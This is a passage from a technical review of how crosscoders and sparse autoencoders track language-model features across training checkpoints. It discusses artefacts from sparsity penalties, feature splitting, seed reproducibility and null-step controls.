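- **Pythia:** 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens;
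- **OLMo:** 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens;
- **BLOOM**, a multilingual model: 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens.

The Pythia labels fit steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000 if one step counts as a round 2 million tokens.

They trained crosscoders on pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and on the last three checkpoints of each model. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents and trained on 400 million tokens, with three random seeds. Training took about 6 hours for a pair and about 12 for a triplet on one A100 processor.

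Bayazit and colleagues measured what the crosscoders miss by replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions and recording the rise in prediction loss. For the Pythia triplet, the loss rose by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at the end. For the OLMo triplet, the rise grew from 0.12 to 0.43. They point out that less trained models already have a high loss, so a poor reconstruction raises it less. Still, the large rise at the end means that the dictionary leaves out much of what the final Pythia model uses, possibly including features that formed late.

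In Pythia, the latents that mattered early mostly responded to particular tokens, such as words ending in "-ans". Those that mattered later responded to broader groups, such as prepositions or nouns formed from verbs. The annotators described each latent without knowing which checkpoint it belonged to, which reduces the risk that they saw abstraction where they expected it.

Bayazit and colleagues report that in BLOOM, latents for single languages merged into latents shared across languages. The crosscoder can't show such a merger directly, because each latent has one activation per token for all three checkpoints. A latent that fires on both "that" and "que" therefore fires on both from the first checkpoint. The merger can appear only as a rise in that latent's influence and a fall in the influence of the single-language latents.

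They listed the ten most important latents for each language at each checkpoint, and the lists overlapped most at the last checkpoint (341 billion tokens). This overlap is their strongest quantitative evidence for sharing between languages, but it may reflect shared handling of punctuation as much as shared grammar. Among the latents specific to that checkpoint, at least seven appear in both the English and the French annotations. Two of these respond to punctuation or brackets, and the annotators could not describe the other five.

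### Relative indirect effect

A latent can have a long decoder direction at a checkpoint without affecting the model's answers. Bayazit and colleagues therefore compare causal importance instead of decoder norms. For a prompt $x$ with a correct and a wrong next token, they define

$$m(x)=\log p(\text{wrong}\mid x)-\log p(\text{correct}\mid x).$$

The indirect effect (IE) of a latent is the rise in $m$ when its activation is set to zero. Suppose the model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, so $m$ is −1.10. Without the latent, both have a probability of 0.4, and $m$ is 0. The indirect effect is 1.10, which means the latent was helping. The relative indirect effect (RelIE) divides the size of this effect at one checkpoint by the total over all checkpoints:

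$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{(t)}=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(t)}|}{\sum_{u\in T}|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(u)}|}.$$

A latent's share at each checkpoint is its effect there divided by the sum of its effects at all the checkpoints, so effects of 1.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three checkpoints give shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35. For pairs of checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues call a latent specific to the earlier checkpoint if the later one's share is below 0.3, and specific to the later checkpoint if that share is above 0.7.

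Removing 16,384 latents one at a time would be slow, so they estimated all the effects together from gradients at ten points between each latent's normal activation and zero. They checked the estimates by removing the ten most important latents for each task and checkpoint. The ranking by RelIE had an average correlation of about 0.95 with the ranking by measured effects, in both Pythia and OLMo. For the ranking by relative decoder norm, the correlation was 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo. The agreement for RelIE supports the gradient estimates, because RelIE and the removal test measure the same quantity in different ways, but it doesn't show whether a latent represents the same feature at every checkpoint.

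RelIE has several properties that affect how births look:

- It ignores the sign of the effect. A latent that helps agreement at one checkpoint and equally hurts it at another gets a share of 0.5 at each.
- Bayazit and colleagues average effects over all prompts and set averages below 0.1 to zero. A latent that fires on 2% of the prompts would need an effect of 5 on each of them to reach 0.1.
- With this floor, a small change can look like a birth. If an effect grows from 0.09 to 0.11, the later checkpoint gets a share of 1.00.

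It isn't clear where the floor enters the calculation, though. Some published shares are 0.01, and an effect of at least 0.1 can be 1% of the total only if the total is at least 10, which is implausibly large for one latent.

Changes in the model's output layer may also cause an apparent birth. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues) found that a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's activations at step 512 whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. A latent for that information would have little effect on the answers until the output layer learned to use it, so its RelIE would show when the model began using the feature, not when the feature formed.

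### The latent for "woman"

Latent 7,489 in the Pythia triplet responds to the singular noun "woman". Its RelIE is 0.55 at 1 billion tokens, 0.10 at 4 billion and 0.34 at 286 billion, so it seems to matter, then hardly matter, then matter again. A latent for "man" dips further, with shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at the same checkpoints.

One reading is that the model really did rely less on these words for a while. By 4 billion tokens, it may have learned a general way of telling singular from plural, and later gone back to using information about individual words. A separate crosscoder trained on the first two of these checkpoints supports the early decline. Its latent for "woman" has about 2.6 times as large an effect at 1 billion tokens as at 4 billion, compared with 5.5 times in the triplet.

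The crosscoder for the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens provides no such support for the recovery, since none of its annotated latents responds to "woman". This isn't strong evidence against the recovery, because Bayazit and colleagues annotated only the most important latents, and some of those have no description.

Alternatively, the model may have used the word all along, with a different latent representing it at 4 billion tokens. Seven of the annotated latents in the triplet are specific to that checkpoint. Two of those seven have no description, and either could fire on "woman". The same two could also replace the latent that responds to "man", so the two dips are not independent evidence.

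Researchers could distinguish these readings by adding up the effects of all latents that fire on "woman" and of the reconstruction error. If the total stays level while latent 7,489's share falls, another part of the dictionary has taken over its role. If the total falls too, the model depends less on the word. More checkpoints would also help, because the dip appears at only one, and more than 98% of Pythia's training lies between that checkpoint and the next.

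If crosscoders from all three seeds contained a "woman" latent with the same dip, the result would be much less likely to depend on how one dictionary divided the activations. Bayazit and colleagues don't report this comparison, only averages across the seeds for reconstruction loss, active latents and dead latents.

### A crosscoder for 32 Pythia checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints at once, at layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B. They used all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 later ones, with 800 million tokens of text. Their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 latents. With an encoder and a decoder for every checkpoint, it had about 4.8 billion weights, or 30 times as many as the model.

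They also changed the activation rule. A latent's shared activation $z_i$ counts at checkpoint $t$ only if

$$z_i\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{(t)}\rVert>\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is a learned threshold. For example, with a threshold of 1 and norms of 0.5 and 2 at two checkpoints, a latent needs an activation above 2 at the first and above 0.5 at the second. It can therefore fire on fewer tokens at one checkpoint than at another, but only by dropping the tokens on which its activation is weakest. It can't switch to a different set of tokens.

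Ge and colleagues date a latent's emergence by following its decoder norm across the checkpoints and recording when it peaks. They describe two main groups. Some latents are present at random initialization, drop and recover around step 128, and then slowly fade. Others begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later times.

Latents that respond to the previous token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Latents for induction, which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did latents that respond to a particular context. This order makes sense because the known mechanism for induction depends on information about previous tokens. For latents in general, the link between timing and complexity is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 latents, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31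 with peak time, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

Most of the latents that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. A latent that forms at step 1,000 can last for at most 66%, since only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come at or after that step. A latent that forms at step 14,000 and lasts to the end is present at only 38% of the checkpoints, but for 90% of training.

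Ge and colleagues also report a turning point in the decoder directions around step 1,000. Directions before it are almost at right angles to those after it, and later changes are more gradual. But these figures are for latents that form during training, most of which have very short decoder vectors before step 1,000. The direction of a vector close to zero is mostly noise, so part of the turning point may be another sign of these latents emerging rather than a rotation of existing features.

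### Does a decoder norm measure the feature?

Linear probes provide a partial check on the decoder norms. Ge and colleagues trained these simple classifiers at every checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether a latent fires. A probe should have high error where the feature is missing, so if the norms track the feature, error should be high where the norm is low. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across latents.

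This makes it unlikely that low norms are generally artefacts. But much of the correlation could come from the large difference between checkpoints before and after step 1,000. A latent with one false dip in its norm could also still have a high correlation. Ge and colleagues ran the check on their smallest dictionary, with 6,144 latents, while most of the results for Pythia-160M come from the largest.

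Decoder norms also depend on how the activations are scaled. Ge and colleagues rescale every checkpoint's activations to the same average length, so a decoder norm measures a latent's strength relative to everything else at that checkpoint. In a GPT-2 model, information about word position initially made up most of the activation's length, so after rescaling, the norms of the token latents started low and peaked only later. Someone who looked only at the norms could wrongly conclude that the token latents formed gradually.

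Ge and colleagues repeated the analysis on two Pythia-160M models with different seeds and on the GPT-2 model, with different text, and with 16 checkpoints instead of 32. The broad pattern held, and new latents began to form around step 1,000 each time. These checks didn't include a second crosscoder trained on the same activations with another random seed or sparsity weight, so they don't show whether a particular latent would form at the same step again.

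### How the penalty creates checkpoint-specific latents

The L1 penalty can remove a weak feature from a checkpoint. Suppose a feature has strength $a$ at some checkpoint whenever it is present, and the latent that captures it adds an amount $w$ in the same direction. The loss at that checkpoint is $(a-w)^2+\lambda w$, and the best value is

$$w=\max\Big(a-\frac{\lambda}{2},\,0\Big).$$

The penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every strength, and anything at or below $\lambda/2$ becomes zero. With $\lambda=2$, a feature with a strength of 0.9 at one checkpoint and 5 at a later one gets contributions of 0 and 4. The relative decoder norms are then 0 and 1, so the feature seems new at the later checkpoint even though it was already present at the earlier one with 18% of its later strength.

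Indirect effects have the same problem. A latent whose decoder norm is zero at a checkpoint adds nothing to the reconstruction there, so removing it can't change the answer. The true feature ends up in the reconstruction error, and the latent's RelIE share at that checkpoint is zero.

Bayazit and colleagues used a coefficient of 2. Their coefficient, dictionary size, batch size, learning rate and initial decoder norm match the defaults in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which says its settings came from intuition, not systematic tuning. The number of features this coefficient removes depends on the scale of the activations. Training the same triplet with coefficients of 1 and 4 would show which feature births depend on the coefficient.

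A crosscoder can also split one feature between two latents, and the L1 penalty does not prevent this. Suppose a feature has strength 1 at both of two checkpoints. A single latent with decoder norms of 1 and 1 incurs a penalty of $\lambda(1+1)=2\lambda$. Two latents that fire on the same tokens, one with norms of 1 and 0 and the other with norms of 0 and 1, incur the same total penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. One feature then seems to disappear between the checkpoints and another to appear, although the original feature did not change.

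Ge and colleagues argue that crosscoders should rarely split a feature this way, because splitting uses up a latent that could represent something else. Their penalty replaces the L1 term with one that levels off for large contributions, but it still adds up a separate term for each checkpoint, so like L1 it neither encourages nor discourages splitting. Only the limited size of the dictionary discourages it, and this effect weakens as the dictionary grows.

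Ge and colleagues found three latents in their largest dictionary that fit this explanation. Latents 66,688, 53,542 and 42,307 all respond to long passages of repeated text, but they appear and disappear abruptly at different points in training, and no two exist at the same time. They then counted the latents with similar decoder directions in dictionaries of different sizes. About one such latent was active at almost every checkpoint after step 2,000, but the total number over the whole run rose as the dictionary grew.

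Such splitting was rare and mostly affected latents that fire often. Ge and colleagues suspect that the feature's firing pattern changes slightly during training, which would make separate latents worthwhile. Even so, a gradual refinement appears in the dictionary as several abrupt births and deaths. Anyone counting these should first check whether a latent with a similar direction starts where another one ends.

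### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

The problem is best known from comparisons between a base model and its chat version, which researchers use to find the features that fine-tuning added. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem with a test called latent scaling and a different way of making the latents sparse.

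The idea behind latent scaling is to measure a latent's strength at each checkpoint again without the sparsity penalty. One version works as follows. Take the latent's later decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, subtract the contributions of all other latents from the activation at checkpoint $t$, and call the rest $\mathbf{r}^{(t)}$. Then find the scale $\beta^{(t)}$ that best explains this rest:

$$\beta^{(t)}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_{x}\big\lVert\mathbf{r}^{(t)}(x)-\beta\,z_i(x)\,\mathbf{d}_i\big\rVert^2.$$

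In the example with strengths of 0.9 and 5, the later contribution was 4, so the scales are $0.9/4=0.225$ and $5/4=1.25$. Their ratio is 0.18, the feature's true relative strength at the earlier checkpoint. If the feature were really absent there, the ratio would be close to zero.

This version would miss a feature that a different latent now represents, because the subtraction removes that latent's contribution. A researcher can catch such cases by leaving in the contributions of other latents that fire on the same tokens. If the scale then rises from nearly zero to about one, the feature was present but represented by another latent.

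The calculation also assumes that the feature keeps its direction, which is more reasonable for fine-tuning than for the first few thousand steps of pretraining. If the direction has turned by 90 degrees, $\beta$ is zero even if the feature is as strong as ever. Fitting a new direction at each checkpoint instead of only a scale, as linear probing does, would avoid this problem.

BatchTopK tries to prevent the artefacts during training. It keeps a fixed number of latent activations for a whole batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. For the crosscoder, Minder and colleagues rank the activations by

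$$v_i(x)=z_i(x)\big(\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

The loss contains the reconstruction errors of both models and a term that helps dead latents recover, but no penalty on decoder norms, so nothing pushes a weak contribution of 0.9 down to zero. Splitting a feature between two latents also becomes inefficient, because the pair uses two of the limited slots for active latents on every token where the feature occurs, while a shared latent uses one.

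With many checkpoints, the same ranking could hide features that exist only briefly. If the score adds up the norms at 32 checkpoints, a latent present at all of them scores 32 times as high as an equally active latent present at only one. BatchTopK would then reduce false births but might miss some real ones. Ranking by the largest norm instead of the sum would remove the advantage of long-lasting latents.

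### A crosscoder for weights

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues applied the method to Pythia's weights instead of its activations. They studied the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's last vector into scores for the next token and has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Their crosscoder represents each token's row at 32 checkpoints with one shared list of latent activations, so it needs no text. A birth here means that a group of tokens begins to share a direction in the output weights, not that the model begins to recognise something in its input.

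For Pythia-160M, they compared a crosscoder with separately trained SAEs of the same width:

| | One crosscoder | 32 separate SAEs | SAE for the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 8,192 | 8,192 each | 8,192 |
| Parameters | 403 million | 12.6 million each, 403 million in total | 12.6 million |
| Variance explained | 0.776 | 0.729 to 0.824 | 0.793 at the final checkpoint |
| Active latents per row | 204 | 925 to 1,150 | 1,088 |

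The crosscoder has as many parameters as the 32 SAEs together, but it explains about as much variance with roughly a fifth as many active latents. Some of that advantage may come from longer training, since the crosscoder went through the data 300 times and the separate SAEs 100 times. The gain in sparsity may also not carry over to activations, where Ge and colleagues found similar numbers of active latents in crosscoders and separate SAEs.

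For their main results on Pythia-160M, He and colleagues used a larger crosscoder with 24,576 latents. It explains 92% of the variance with 286 active latents per row. But it has 1.21 billion parameters, almost as many as the roughly 1.24 billion numbers in the 32 unembedding matrices it was trained on, so a good fit on the training data is weak evidence that the latents reflect real structure.

Tests on checkpoints that the crosscoder was not trained on are more informative. He et al. interpolated the encoders and decoders of neighbouring checkpoints, and the crosscoder with 8,192 latents reconstructed activations from the test checkpoints almost as well as those from the training checkpoints. All eight test checkpoints came at or after step 10,000, so the earlier, most eventful part of training remains untested.

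### What depends on the settings

The same study provides the kind of check that the activation crosscoders lack. He and colleagues sorted latents by how their decoder norms changed over training, then repeated this for 21 Pythia dictionaries. With the same settings and different seeds, the shares of early, persistent and late latents differed by only about one percentage point. With different sparsity weights, they changed enormously. These are the results for Pythia-160M with 8,192 latents:

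| Sparsity weight | Strong early, then fading | Persistent | Weak early, then strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46% | 1% | 53% |
| 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |

The fits at 1.0 and 1.8 also had an extra loss term for dead latents. That term probably isn't the cause, because a fit at 0.4 with the same term gave almost the same shares as the fits at 0.3.

Shrinkage of weak decoders would produce the opposite trend, with more checkpoint-specific latents as the penalty grows. The extra penalty on latents that are often active may matter more here, because it counts their activity over all checkpoints together. A latent that is active on 1% of rows at every checkpoint adds 0.020 to the penalty. Two latents that each cover half of the checkpoints add 0.015 together, so dividing a feature over time lowers the penalty. This doesn't explain why the persistent share rises with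 the sparsity weight, but it means the number of early and late latents partly reflects the design of the loss.

The choice of checkpoints can matter just as much. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of latents were strong early and then faded. He et al. trained another dictionary on 32 checkpoints of the same model, starting at step 256 instead of step 0, and the share fell to 0.02%. The share was still 25% when they kept the main dictionary but looked only at its decoder norms from step 256 onwards, so the later starting point alone doesn't explain the drop. Adding checkpoints near the start of training therefore changed how the crosscoder divided the later checkpoints' activations into latents.

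The timing of the overall change varied much less. He and colleagues combined six measures of how much the latents change between neighbouring checkpoints and looked for the period when all six were high. In 20 of the 21 dictionaries, that period ran from step 512 to about step 1,600. In the other, it ran from step 1,000 to about step 3,200.

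## What changes when only the dictionary is refitted

If a researcher trains two dictionaries on the same checkpoint, any unmatched latents must come from the fitting, because the model is the same. A second dictionary trained with the same recipe but a different random seed is a seed replicate. Its unmatched latents show how many births and deaths a comparison between two checkpoints could contain even if the model had not changed.

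### Seed replicates

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, at the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. (An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately.) They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Their matching rule requires a similarity of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder, and by that rule the SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. If the two SAEs had come from neighbouring checkpoints, 58% of latents would have been recorded as dying and an equal number as being born.

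The shared fraction was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. In Pythia-160M, the fraction fell as the dictionary grew and as more latents were active per token. It was also lower in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle ones. A tracking study that compares layers or dictionary sizes therefore needs a separate baseline for each layer or size.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs with other seeds. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each dictionary, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight ($0.58^8\approx0.013$). So latents must differ greatly in stability, with some reappearing almost every time and others almost never.

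A latent with a clear meaning may not reappear when the dictionary is refitted. One dictionary had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of longer words. In a checkpoint study, it would have looked as if a well-understood feature had disappeared.

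Firing frequency is also an imperfect predictor of whether a latent recurs. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents tended to recur, but many unmatched latents fired more often than the average latent shared by all nine dictionaries.

### Measuring the stability of each latent

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to estimate how reliably each latent returns. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token, and trained on a billion tokens. As in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the order of the data was the same every time. Gerasimov and colleagues took one SAE as the anchor and, for each of its latents, calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a similar decoder direction:

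$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)},\mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

The average was about 0.75. A latent counts as stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By this definition, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

A few replicates are enough to estimate the average, but they give little information about an individual latent. With three replicates, a latent that returns half the time has a one-in-eight chance of matching in all three and looking perfectly stable.

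These differences can produce convincing lineages without any change in the model. If the matches are roughly independent, a latent with a return rate of 0.95 has a 74% chance of surviving six refits in a row, while one with a rate of 0.05 has almost no chance. A study with seven checkpoints would find both persistent and short-lived latents even if all seven were copies of the same model.

Stable latents also fired more often than unstable ones, on an average of 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the unstable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Persistent latents in a tracking study may therefore matter more to the model partly because important latents are easier for an SAE to find again.

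Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, whereas stable ones more often responded to phrases such as "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups using only the descriptions, with 88% accuracy on a balanced test set of 100.

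Abstract features are more likely than features for particular word forms to survive refitting alone, which makes it harder to interpret a finding that they last longer across checkpoints. Several checkpoint studies also report that the share of abstract latents grows during training. The effect of refitting doesn't explain that growth unless SAEs also become more likely to learn abstract latents for some other reason.

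### Reproducible subspaces

Unstable latents still reflect some structure in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the decoder directions of unstable latents effectively occupied about 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main directions of the subspace occupied by one dictionary's unstable latents also fitted another dictionary's unstable latents well. So a new seed may give different latents within much the same region of the activation space.

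The same thing happened in their synthetic experiment. The dictionaries recovered a plane shared by 20 known features, but individual directions within it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Rotation within the plane can't fully explain that rate. Twenty latents spread evenly around the plane would be 18 degrees apart, so after any rotation each would still be within 9 degrees of a latent in the other dictionary and easily pass a threshold of 0.7. The SAEs must also have had too few latents in the plane or mixed its directions with others.

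Every latent in a group can disappear from a refitted dictionary while the subspace the group spans remains. Researchers could compare the subspaces spanned by the old and new groups of latents before recording each disappearance as a separate feature death.

### Instability at the start of training

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable there over a wide range of similarity thresholds, though some latents still received convincing automatic descriptions.

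The false turnover from refitting probably changes during pretraining. A dictionary fitted at step 0 may be hard to reproduce even on the same checkpoint, and dictionaries should become more reproducible as the model learns. Matching across checkpoints would then show a lot of turnover at first and more stability later, much as Stecher and colleagues report for Pythia. Some of the early feature births they report may come from this effect, although they match latents by activation correlation, and single-token latents may recur more reliably by that measure.

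Refitting the dictionary with different random seeds at every checkpoint would separate changes in the model from changes caused by refitting. A single extra refit at the final checkpoint would underestimate how many features seem to appear or disappear early in training only because the dictionary was refitted.

### The design of the SAE

SAEs with an L1 penalty are much more reproducible than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found this on GPT-2 even after allowing for differences in sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

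| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 dictionary was the most reproducible but reconstructed the activations least accurately. BatchTopK gave almost the same results as TopK, so the difference from L1 probably comes from the fixed limit on active latents, whether that limit applies to each token or to a whole batch.

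The synthetic benchmark in *Beyond SAEs* suggests that the difference isn't mainly due to dictionaries repeating the same errors each time, which could also make them reproducible. In one setting with about 12,000 known directions, the ReLU SAE scored 0.53 for agreement between seeds and 0.55 for recovering the true directions. The TopK SAE scored 0.01 and 0.05, although the two explained similar amounts of variance (0.44 and 0.41).

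The training objective also matters. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained some SAEs to preserve GPT-2's predictions without requiring them to reconstruct its activations. The latents of these SAEs were not robust across random seeds.

Turnover is therefore hard to compare between two checkpoint studies that use different SAEs. Xu and colleagues' L1 dictionaries would probably show fewer false deaths than Stecher and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, even without a warm start.

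### Reconstruction converges before the decoder directions

Researchers often stop training an SAE when its reconstruction error levels off, which can be far too early for tracking features, as Liu shows in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Liu trained SAEs with different seeds on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. To compare two dictionaries, Liu found each latent's highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the other dictionary and averaged these values.

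The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). At that point, two dictionaries were no more alike than random ones. The average similarity of the TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the chance level of about 0.30.

Liu found the same delay in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. At layer 21 of Pythia-410M, dictionaries of different sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level after enough training. The formula for random directions gives a chance level of 0.12 to 0.13 for a dictionary of 1,000 to 10,000 latents, so the average best match would be about 0.5 to 0.6, and many latents would still fail a threshold of 0.7.

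High agreement between seeds early in training can also be temporary, so it is not enough to show that a dictionary is highly reproducible. When Liu's training procedure restarted dead latents, the similarity between seeds jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level seen without restarts. Both dictionaries may have restarted their dead latents in similar directions because they reconstructed the same inputs poorly.

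*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a related result for SAEs trained with limited compute on stored activations. When reconstruction appeared to have converged, their decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries. Longer training raised the similarity, but agreement in activations and in effects on the model improved more slowly. The paper therefore recommends testing these separately and comparing every similarity score with its own chance level.

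*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* gives the most useful figures for choosing a training budget. It compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Training tokens | Shared latents, ReLU | Shared latents, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
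| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

After 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAE's reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but most of these pairs were too dissimilar to count as shared.

Even these shares may be higher than SAEs with independent starting weights would produce. The paper gives three examples of matched latents from the ReLU SAEs, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both dictionaries (2,782 in one example and 1,507 in the other). With more than 16,000 latents, this would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent. The SAEs probably shared their starting weights, which tends to make trained dictionaries more alike.

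Tests of usefulness don't reliably reveal poor convergence either. *Diminishing Returns* found that a single latent in a 5-million-token SAE could often identify a concept about as well as one in the 500-million-token SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze the encoder or decoder at random values and trained the rest. In two comparisons, the best frozen version explained 12% to 13% less variance than a fully trained SAE but was only 2% to 4% worse at identifying a concept from one latent.

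### Training budgets in checkpoint studies

The amount of data used to train the dictionaries varies by a factor of more than 3,000 across the checkpoint studies, from 256,000 activations for each of Stecher and colleagues' SAEs to 800 million tokens for Ge and colleagues' crosscoders.

Stecher and colleagues used a twentieth of the training budget at which only 2.2% of BatchTopK latents in Gemma-2-2B were shared. That percentage doesn't apply directly to their results, because they used a different model and dictionary size and matched latents by firing pattern. Their comparison of early and final decoder directions is at greater risk, because two fits this short might produce unrelated directions even on the same checkpoint.

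Refitting noise alone doesn't easily explain the whole curve, though. If the model's directions never changed and refitting added the same noise at every checkpoint, a dictionary from step 40,000 would be no closer to the final one than a dictionary from step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues found that the dictionary directions gradually approached their final values. Either the model's directions changed, or SAEs fitted to later checkpoints were more reproducible. Seed replicates at steps 1,000 and 40,000 would help distinguish these explanations.

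Longer SAE training reduces latent instability but doesn't eliminate it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 experiment, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion training tokens, and that share had levelled off.

### The null step

Seed replicates are the right control when researchers train each dictionary separately. With a warm start, each dictionary starts from the previous one's weights, so the right control is a null step, in which the researcher retrains the existing dictionary with the usual recipe but on activations from an unchanged model. Any movement of the latents then comes from retraining.

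*Null-step control for SAE feature drift* contains the data and weights for an anonymous paper under double-blind review, *Retraining Is the Confound*. The experiments follow a small language model during fine-tuning on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. The model's activations have 896 dimensions, and each dictionary analysed at layer 18 has 7,168 latents.

There are five fine-tuning chains. One uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and has eight checkpoints. The other four use PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and have eight, six, three and three checkpoints. One of these uses shuffled rewards as a control. At every checkpoint, the anonymous team fitted SAEs to layers 6, 12, 18 and 23, starting each from the SAE for the previous checkpoint, which produced 112 dictionaries in total.

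For the control, they retrained the first SAE at each layer on the frozen base model, then repeated this with different seeds. The documentation is inconsistent about the number of extra seeds per layer, which is listed as 12 in one place but is 11 according to the file count. They also trained null chains of seven steps, with three seeds at each layer. For a closer comparison at layer 18, they trained four chains on the changing model and four on the frozen one, all starting from the same base dictionary.

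The longer null chains are useful because you can't predict the drift after seven steps from the drift after one. If each retraining turns the latents independently at random, the turns add up over many rounds, as in the reversed chain example. If the latents instead fluctuate around a fixed solution, they may be no further from their original directions after seven steps than after one.

### What the reported shares measure

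The documentation gives two results for JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18: a raw share of 95.1%, and 91.3% after an adjustment for frozen latents. It doesn't define the share, but it says that both figures can be recalculated from the recorded decoder cosines and fractions of dead latents. The most likely definition is the average drift on the frozen model divided by the average drift on the fine-tuned model:

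$$\text{share}=\frac{1-\overline{\cos}_{\text{null}}}{1-\overline{\cos}_{\text{real}}}.$$

On this reading, retraining the dictionary on an unchanged model moved the decoder directions 95.1% as far as retraining it on the fine-tuned checkpoints did. Most of the apparent drift would then occur without any fine-tuning.

A dead latent keeps its direction and counts as having no drift, so the average drift is divided by the fraction of live latents to give the average per live latent. This adjustment lowers the share if dead latents are more common in the fine-tuning chain than in the null chain. For example, with 10% dead latents in the null chain and 13.6% in the fine-tuning chain, the share falls from 95.1% to $95.1\%\times0.864/0.9=91.3\%$.

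Even with an average share of 95.1%, a few latents could have changed a lot. Suppose the average null drift is 0.10, so the average real drift is about 0.105. Summed over 7,168 latents, the difference is about 37. About 40 latents could account for all of it if each turned by a right angle, raising its drift from 0.10 to 1. Those 40 might be exactly the features that fine-tuning changed.

The size of the drift also doesn't show its direction. If a latent moves the same way in all four chains on the fine-tuned model but not in the null chains, fine-tuning has probably moved it, even if it drifts equally far in both. The layer-18 data include pairwise cosines that can be used to test this. The test needs the null chains because an SAE that hasn't converged may keep moving towards the same solution under every seed. Liu's results suggest that this movement could continue long after reconstruction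 seems to have stopped improving.

These figures come from one small model during fine-tuning. All chains on the changing model at layer 18 use the same sequence of checkpoints. The anonymous team doesn't interpret layer 23 because none of its SAEs reconstructed that layer acceptably. They also exclude an earlier comparison of BatchTopK SAEs because of a training fault.

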